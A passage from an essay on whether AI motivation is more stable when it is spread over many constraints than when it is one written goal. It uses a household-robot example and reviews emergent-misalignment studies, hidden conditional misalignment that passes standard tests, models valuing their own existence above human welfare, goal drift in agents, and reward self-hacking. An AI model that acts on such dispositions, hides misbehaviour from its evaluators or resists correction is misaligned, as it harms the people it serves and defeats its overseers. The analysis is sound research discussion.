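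The AIBO fails even their looser test. It has one region in which biting works and another in which bashing works, but it cannot combine the two to think of a toy that allows neither. The goal "child away from stove" needs this kind of combination, since the robot has to think of the child and the stove in an arrangement that does not exist yet.

Curiosity may lead to concepts that can do this, but it does not by itself provide a reason to protect anyone. In his 2005 message, Loosemore imagined an AI, intelligent enough to read about motivation, that examines its own blueprint and finds only curiosity. It wonders what other pleasures it could build into itself. He thought it would be slightly inclined to add compassion, because most other choices, including indifference, might sooner or later destroy all sentient beings, which are extremely rare. The AI would have no "feelings" either way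 and would simply decide.

A curious AI might well ask itself why it should preserve sentient beings, but its answer would depend on what it already cared about. Their rarity is a reason to preserve them only for a system that already cares about rare things. An AI motivated by learning progress would have a reason to keep people around for as long as it was learning from them. Its makers would do better to build in the other motives themselves.

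### What infants start with

Human infants are an example of a system that gathers its own experience. Oudeyer and colleagues cite the psychologist Robert White's argument that needs such as hunger and safety cannot explain why animals explore. They also note that an infant will often ignore the toy an adult has chosen and play with keys or a magazine. This fits the idea that curiosity is a motive in its own right, but it does not show that curiosity would be enough by itself, because infants have other motives from the start.

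Researchers disagree about how much infants do start with. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) want to build AI systems that learn as children do, and they assume a set of innate competences. Still, the newborn in their example can hardly see and cannot tell his father carrying blocks from shadows on the wall. Two years later, he notices that his father's arms are full and runs to open the closet door for him. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose book *What Babies Know* they recommend, credits infants with much more, and argues that they have innate systems for representing such things as objects, places and other people.

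Some experiments suggest that newborns already have preferences. Mark Johnson and colleagues reported in 1991 that newborns follow a moving face-like pattern further with their eyes than a scrambled one. Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer found in 1980 that babies less than three days old changed the rhythm of their sucking to hear a recording of their mother rather than another woman. These babies chose consistently between two options, though they had probably learned the voice before birth.

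Neither result shows that a newborn has a concept of a person. A simple detector could be enough to follow a face. Stefik and Price quote two developmental psychologists, Celia Brownell and Claire Kopp, who warn about the temptation to "adultomorphize" small children, whose minds we can only infer from their behavior.

Fodor would have rejected the idea of a time before concepts. He held that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis about what it applies to, and that a mind needs the concept to form the hypothesis. On this view, all basic concepts are innate. This may be a fair objection to programs that learn by testing explicit hypotheses. But a neural network learns by adjusting many weights, and it can learn to distinguish children from dolls without an explicit hypothesis about the difference.

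Whether a human being has concepts yet is probably a matter of degree. Infants seem to have preferences that draw them towards people while their concept of a person is still forming. Byrnes recommends a built-in attraction to faces and speech, which would copy this in the robot. Its makers would have to drop the assumption that it starts with nothing, but the detectors that produce the attraction need not be concepts.

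### Learning concepts without a motive

The bootstrapping argument assumes that a system cannot learn concepts without a motive. According to Licato and Bringsjord, followers of the psychologist Jean Piaget generally hold a similar view, that learning is "an interactive process in which the agent is actively involved" and does not come from passive exposure to events.

Language models are a strong counterexample. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The training program then computes the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct continuation. If the text is "the child burnt her hand on the" and the model gives the correct word, "stove", a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the probability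 rises, say to 0.25, and the loss falls to 1.39. After a vast number of such steps, the model has usable representations of children, stoves and burns, which researchers can detect with probes. The model does not select any of the texts, and nobody has yet given it a task.

The training program reduces the model's loss by changing the model from outside, and the model cannot look for easier texts or skip the hard ones. A defender of the argument could still say that the model had a motive, to reduce its loss, but then a straight line that a statistician fits to points on a graph would have a motive too. The third step of the argument would be true of anything that learns, so the robot's makers would learn nothing from it.

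So pretraining refutes the claim that a system can learn concepts only if something motivates it. Human motives still played a part, because the texts recorded what people had learned from pain and curiosity over thousands of years, and other people chose which texts to include. A robot alone in a house has no such collection to learn from, and somebody or something has to determine where it points its camera.

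Its makers could do a lot of this for it. They could train it on videos from other homes or push it from room to room. It would be harder to teach it what its arm does without moving the arm. Random movements could provide some of this experience, and in Bhaskara and Wang's open grid they worked better than several kinds of curiosity. On the play mat, though, random actions rarely affected the toys, and in the nine-room maze the agents without curiosity never reached the last room. The argument is most defensible as a claim about efficiency. The larger the world and the rarer the useful experiences, the less a robot will learn unless something directs it towards them.

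A system may eventually have to choose its own data, by deciding what to read next or which experiment to run, and it needs some standard for choosing. A pretrained system already has concepts in which to state that standard, so an explicit goal such as "find out what frightens the child" would be enough. The bootstrapping argument therefore applies fully only to a system that has to gather its first experience by itself.

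### Having concepts and wanting nothing

If a model can learn what a child is without wanting anything, it may still want nothing afterwards. Public discussion often assumes otherwise. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes Yuval Noah Harari telling an audience at Davos in January that AI agents have shown they "can acquire the will to survive". The article suggests that such stories frighten people because a machine that wants something is more alarming than one that only knows a lot.

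Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that people carry this expectation over from animals. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that evolution selected whole organisms for surviving and reproducing, so every animal ability developed to help keep the animal alive. Training instead keeps the settings of a model that reduce the loss on its tasks, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the model continues to exist. He therefore expects training to produce what he calls responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees, writing in *What Does AI Want?* that if nobody asks these systems anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time".

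Despite his essay's title, Drexler accepts that AI systems can represent goals and act on them, including the goal of survival, because they have learned from texts by people who want to survive. He thinks these goals are patterns that a context can activate, and that developers can change them more easily than a drive on which everything else depends. He also lists conditions under which a system might start to preserve itself, including reinforcement learning, certain design choices and economic pressure. But he thinks even reinforcement learning has limited effects, since training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often. Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments about self-preservation apply only to systems that act on final goals, and Drexler does not think a system has such goals just because it is intelligent.

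This is convincing for pretraining, where the model has no actions to take and no future to protect. It is less convincing for systems that developers then train on long tasks. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a system which can carry out such tasks must keep steering towards an outcome when it meets obstacles, and that this is wanting in a behavioural sense. If the household robot has learned to bring the cup even when the door is locked, the light is off and the cat is on the table, it will work around these obstacles whether or not we say it really wants the cup in the kitchen. It could learn this persistence even if the loss had no explicit term for it.

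The discussion of Soares's essay includes the opposing claim that language models do not seem to have preferences that stay the same over time unless a prompt or a surrounding program gives them some. Another participant objected to Soares that people can work out plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. The reply was that this shows only that one can plan for X without wanting X, when the question was whether one can plan without wanting anything at all. The person in the example presumably still wanted something, such as to win the argument.

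Drexler and Soares disagree less about present systems than they appear to. A language model can pursue a represented end as soon as it is prompted, because it already has the concepts to represent it. How long it keeps to that end depends on its training and on the program around it. The AIBO, by contrast, kept going in a recognisable direction for hours, although it could not have represented where it was going.

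This gives the household robot's makers an option they did not have in 2005, which is to install a network that has already learned from text and video. On its first morning, the robot might recognise the child and the stove and correctly predict the burn, but nothing in pretraining would make it cross the kitchen to prevent it. The robot would no longer need curiosity to acquire the concept of a child, though it would still have to explore to learn about this particular child and these particular stairs. Its makers could also write "keep the child safe" on its goal stack that morning, in words it understood about as well as most people do, but they would then have to find out how reliably it acted on them.

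## Whether spread-out motivation is more stable than a single top goal

Suppose that after a year the robot really does try to keep the child safe. Its makers need this to last through years of learning, software updates and the occasional hardware fault. In his 2011 post, Loosemore made three claims about an AGI whose motivation consists of many weak constraints, and which starts out wanting to help people because it feels that it belongs with them:

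1. It can only develop new ideas about how to behave that are consistent with this motivation.
2. If it gets the chance to redesign itself, it will keep its motivation consistent with the original, so its motives will not drift.
3. If a cosmic ray strikes the motivation module, the damage is very unlikely to leave it with violent motives. That would be like a cosmic ray damaging your body in such a way that you had a working third arm a second later.

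He gave the same reason for all three. A bizarre new motive would break many constraints that reinforce one another, so the system "is always settling back toward a large global attractor". An attractor is a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl.

The claim about redesign gives little reason to prefer his design. Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity implies that a system with one written goal would protect that goal too. This might even be easier, since a system with diffuse motivation would have to predict how new code would affect thousands of constraints at once.

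The claim about damage is more plausible. If a fault reverses the sign of a utility function, the system will look for the worst outcome instead of the best, whereas the same fault in one weak constraint would hardly matter. But a system with spread-out motivation can still have a single point of failure. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write pleasant text. Its dispositions were spread over many millions of weights, but a single reward number shaped them all, and a programming error reversed that number's sign. After a night of training, the model was producing the sexually explicit text that people had been told to rate lowest.

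### A hundred constraints

Suppose the robot considers locking the child in the playroom while it cleans. Of a hundred equally strong constraints, forty count in favour of the plan, because the floor would stay clean and she would be away from the stove. The other sixty count against it, because she would cry, her parents would object and she might need the toilet.

| Opposing constraints that reverse | In favour | Against | Net support for the plan |
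|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| 1 | 41 | 59 | −18 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 11 | 51 | 49 | +2 |

One faulty constraint makes almost no difference, as Loosemore claimed. If faulty constraints had no effect instead of reversing, 21 of them would have to fail for the plan to be accepted.

How safe this makes the child depends on whether the constraints fail independently. Suppose each constraint opposing the plan has a 5 per cent chance of reversing. If they reverse independently, the chance that 11 or more do so is about 1 in 6,000. But suppose 20 of them rely on the same mechanism for recognising children, which has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a visiting child for a large doll. The system would then treat her crying as a noise the doll makes, and her as a toy that belongs in the playroom. All 20 constraints would reverse together, and the plan would win by 60 to 40. The chance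 of disaster would be at least 1 in 20, roughly 300 times as high as in the independent case and no lower than with a single goal that has the same weakness.

So Loosemore's claim about damage needs the independence that he asserted in the debate about alien concepts but didn't test.

Another problem with his claim about new ideas is that the constraints change as the robot learns. If two constraints that oppose the plan switch to supporting it each year, perhaps because the parents praise the robot whenever the house is quiet, net support for the plan rises from −20 to 0 in five years and to +4 in six. The robot never adopts an idea that clashes badly with the constraints it has at the time. It always settles back towards its attractor, which moves as the constraints change.

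### Would a fallible reasoner act on a perverse goal?

In 2014, Loosemore argued that even a system built around written goals would not go as wrong as people feared. He disputed a scenario in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip, and continues even after its programmers protest that they meant nothing of the kind.

Loosemore thought that to carry on despite its programmers' protest, the AI would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But an AI clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that it often has to cut a search short, so its conclusion may depend on where it stopped. The protest is evidence that something of this sort has gone wrong. An AI that knew all this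 and still refused to reconsider would contain a blatant contradiction. Loosemore expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system.

His critics reply that understanding what the designers meant does not create a motive to do it. The robot that plans to reduce the crying by putting a cushion over its microphone may know what its makers meant, and accept that any of its beliefs could be mistaken. That doubt gives it a reason to check whether the cushion muffles the sound, but not to give up the plan, because the plan does reduce the crying it detects. The makers also cannot wait until the robot is intelligent enough to work out what they should have written, because the goal they write at the start determines whether the more intelligent robot will be interested in the answer.

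I think the reply succeeds against the argument from fallibility alone. A system can doubt its conclusions without doubting its goal, since a goal is not a conclusion about what somebody intended. But Loosemore's argument works when the goal refers to people's intentions. If the robot's goal is to do what the parents would want, their protest is evidence that it has misjudged what they want, and a robot that knows it can be wrong has a reason to stop.

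Loosemore also wanted to build in checking code, which would compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had worried that an AI might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. In the longer version of his essay, Loosemore asks why the AI would not have to check with the programmers before rewiring them. He thinks the scenario works only because Yudkowsky lets efficiency override everything else, and designers could easily give it a lower priority. This is a fair answer to the scenario as Yudkowsky described it. But checking code is a motive that somebody has to put there, as the critics were saying. A swarm system would need it too, in the form of strong links between a person's protest and stopping.

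### Narrow training with broad effects

Trained neural networks provide the best evidence so far on whether spreading motivation out makes it stable. Like Loosemore's design, a language model spreads its dispositions over a huge number of small elements. But it has no relaxation process or separate motivation system, and a single training signal adjusts all its weights. Its failures are therefore stronger evidence against the general idea that spread-out motivation is stable than against his design.

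In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) summarises the design in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. After the training, the model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent on a longer list of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

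They called this emergent misalignment. It is as if training the robot to leave the fridge door open had also made it spiteful towards the child.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight fields other than code, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on good advice in the same fields did not have this effect. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer.

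Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after training. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding that feature to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppressed the bad behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in four other models, where strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They traced these features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. In Nadaf's experiments on one model, blocking a small set of internal directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but also prevented the model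 from learning the narrow task.

If these accounts are right, many of a model's good dispositions depend on a few shared features, much as 20 of the robot's constraints depended on one way of recognising children. A model may have learned separately not to recommend crimes, not to praise dictators and not to give dangerous medical advice, but training that strengthens its idea of a villain can weaken all three.

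Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the model's internal activity before any harmful training. The closer the question, the more malicious the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also extracted the internal direction associated with misalignment from models trained on different data. For one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

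Their account is somewhat more favorable to Loosemore, since it suggests that the damage weakens with distance from the training data. But it doesn't support the assumption that constraints fail independently, because answers to questions close to that data still go wrong together.

Other researchers question how much the rates mean. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this kind of research, describes a model trained only on odd aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9 per cent) counted as misaligned, which is close to some rates reported after training on insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 training datasets on 3,202 items and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. They regard the cause as an open question. Nadaf also could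 not reproduce the security-course comparison in his models' behaviour. Those trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the course version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

These findings count against Loosemore's claim about new ideas, since a few thousand examples on one topic led to behaviour that conflicted with much of what the model had learned before. They don't refute his claim about cosmic rays, because fine-tuning is not random damage. Every step pushes many weights in whatever direction makes the bad examples more likely. Even in Betley's experiment, most answers remained acceptable.

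Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour on their tests with about 200 harmless examples. This looks like a return to an attractor, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that such repairs can hide the problem. The researchers trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when asked to format their reply as code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

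So a network can have more than one attractor, and the context may determine which one it settles into. For example, a robot could be gentle with the child in every room where its makers test it but careless with her on a boat.

### Consistent preferences

A system with diffuse motivation might also be unstable in a more basic way, by preferring one thing today and the opposite tomorrow. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for such contradictions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly made each model choose which of two it would prefer by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so that a habit of choosing "A" would look like indifference between the two outcomes.

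They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a parrot has an average utility of 1, a kettle has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

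Larger models fitted this pattern better and had fewer circular preferences. If every preference were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would be circular, but for the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were. Nobody had written a utility function into these models, so these results are good evidence that diffuse dispositions can produce consistent choices.

The preferences themselves were less reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being. A network can therefore have consistent preferences that its developers never wanted, so consistency alone doesn't show that its choices are good.

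People disagree about how much the answers reveal about a model's motivation. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which accepts the finding, mentions the common view that a model's answers only reflect biases in its training data and no coherent set of values. A model might reproduce a ranking that is widespread in human writing without tending to act on it. Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" also prevents a model from saying that it doesn't care or that the question makes no sense. And the test measures what the model says in short exchanges, which may differ from what it does. For example, a robot that always says it prefers a safe child to a clean floor may still vacuum while the child climbs onto the stove.

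### Drifting from a written goal

Language models also let researchers test written goals, because an agent built on one usually starts with its goal in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The goal stays there unchanged while the agent works. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues found that all the agents they evaluated drifted from their goals to some degree during long, demanding tasks with pressure to do something else. They attributed this partly to pattern-matching, since the agents became more likely to continue patterns set by their earlier actions.

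*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, mostly from 2025. Each agent managed investments for a fictional fund with the goal of maximising profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing it to reduce emissions instead. The study measured drift, in effect, as the share of the money in stocks that worked against the goal. Apart from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, the agents showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

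The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps before a newer model took over. Several models that had earlier resisted the pressure continued the drift. Some apparently identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Across all the experiments, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant. The researchers also tested replacing the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept making money, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched.

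Some of the drift came from unclear wording, a small-scale case of the interpretation problem. Some agents bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they already had, and GPT-5-mini improved greatly when the prompt explicitly applied the goal to existing holdings as well.

These results limit what the robot's owner can learn by reading its goal stack. An agent's to-do list is evidence of what it will do only as far as training makes it follow the list, and the list competes with everything else in the context. If the robot replaces an older machine that had been neglecting the child to clean the floors, it might read the goal "child safe" and still continue cleaning. A conventional planner doesn't have this weakness because it follows a fixed means-ends procedure. The experiments are therefore evidence against written goals that a trained network can weigh against other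 influences, not against goal stacks in general.

### Four ways for goals to change

Neither design is safe from every kind of goal change. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish four ways a learning system's effective goals can change.

| Kind of change | What happens | An example with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | The system comes to value different things | After much praise for tidying, it values a tidy playroom more than a child who plays in it |
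| Representation drift | The system interprets the same goal differently as it learns | It reclassifies a tall ten-year-old as an adult and stops watching her |
| Motivation hacking | The system edits its own motivation to make it easier to satisfy | It sets its reward permanently to the maximum |
| Representation hacking | The system changes its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled | It spends its days watching a simulated child who never falls |

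Preventing motivation from drifting tends to make it more vulnerable to changes in concepts. Motivation drifts in people because means become ends, as happened with Byrnes's phone. Designers could prevent this by hard-wiring an AGI's goals, but then nothing would compensate if the concepts in those goals changed. In people, a means that has become an end can compensate. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor, because they had come to value helping for its own sake.

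They read Loosemore's proposal as a variant of this idea. If very many concepts have motivational value, their "center of gravity" protects the system when one concept shifts. This seems to me the best argument for his design. If the robot no longer classes the ten-year-old as a child, it may still respond to her voice, her habit of climbing on things and her parents' requests. But this protects only against representation drift. Emergent misalignment looks more like motivation drift, which has more opportunities to occur when there are many small values that can each change through experience.

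Motivation hacking raises a different difficulty. Herd and colleagues imagine someone who could have a device implanted that would keep them in permanent ecstasy without harming their health. The person should accept if they judge the offer by the total reward they would receive, but refuse if they judge it by their current goals, such as bringing up their children, because they would no longer pursue those goals. A system that predicts the results of each action and evaluates them by its present goals should therefore leave its motivation alone. But these predictions take a lot of computation, and a system could hardly make them for every thought. Although they do not regard the problem as solved, Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which quick learned values guide the system's thoughts, while important actions, such as editing itself, require a full prediction.

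### Goals that restrain one another

A designer can also spread motivation over several whole goals instead of thousands of small constraints. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, proposes giving an AI several independent goals that compete, as he thinks people's goals do. If one is badly specified, the others limit the damage. To stop the system from pursuing anything obsessively, he adds a fatigue process that makes it more likely to switch goals the longer it has suppressed the others.

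Suppose the robot's makers have defined its safety goal so badly that locking the child in the playroom would fully satisfy it. A goal of having company would count against this plan, because the robot would be alone, and so would a goal of pleasing the parents. The robot might then find a better plan, such as playing with the child in the garden.

The robot might also lock itself in with the child, which would satisfy its goals of both safety and company. Muraven notes that people tend to prefer actions that serve several goals at once. Conflict between goals protects the child only if the competing goals count against the same bad plans. This is the earlier question about independent constraints, with five goals instead of a hundred constraints. Fatigue could also be dangerous, because the mechanism that stops the robot from following her around the house all day could make it turn away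 while she is in the paddling pool.

Muraven acknowledges that a system with spread-out motivation would be easily distracted, prone to giving up and probably less efficient. He offers no experiments and relies mainly on the fact that people work this way and are reasonably stable. Loosemore also uses people as a model, but he says they are not safe, and he would leave out their selfish and aggressive modules. If Muraven is right that human goals keep each other in check, leaving some out could remove restraints as well as dangers. Nobody knows whether a mind without those modules would be as stable as one with the full range of human motives.

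### The price of a goal nobody can edit

Stability is good only if the motives are good, because the redundancy that protects motives from accidents also makes bad ones harder to correct. Suppose the makers got the hundred constraints wrong, so that 60 favour locking the child in and 40 oppose it. Correcting one of them lowers the net support from +20 to +18, and the makers have to correct 11 before the robot gives up the plan. Muraven acknowledges that his system is highly resistant to change, and expects that trying to remove a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail.

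If a robot has a single written goal, its owner can find and replace a faulty line, provided that the line really controls the robot and the robot allows the change. A trained network has no such line, and when Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after training, none removed the harmful disposition. More training can help, but developers could easily think it had worked when it hadn't, as with the models that misbehaved only when asked for code. Wang and colleagues suggest watching features such as "toxic persona" as an early warning, which would make a network somewhat easier to read. But if Li and colleagues are right that the relevant directions differ between datasets, a monitor built for one kind of failure could miss another.

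Menon and colleagues point out that agents that hold to their goals more firmly may also be harder to correct, and that agents' present tendency to drift limits how long they could keep up a deception. A robot that ignores every distraction from "child safe" might also ignore the parents when they tell it to let the child climb a tree.

The makers could combine the two approaches by letting many learned constraints shape the robot's ordinary behaviour and having a separate program check each serious plan against a short written list before the robot acts. Muraven allows for a few rules that override all other goals. Even Loosemore's logical AI, when it redesigns itself as a swarm, puts the checking code in as secure a place as possible, so his safest system is not entirely spread out. But the separate program would also have to recognise children. If it used the robot's concept of a child,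 it too would take the visiting girl for a doll, so the makers would need to train it on other children in other houses.
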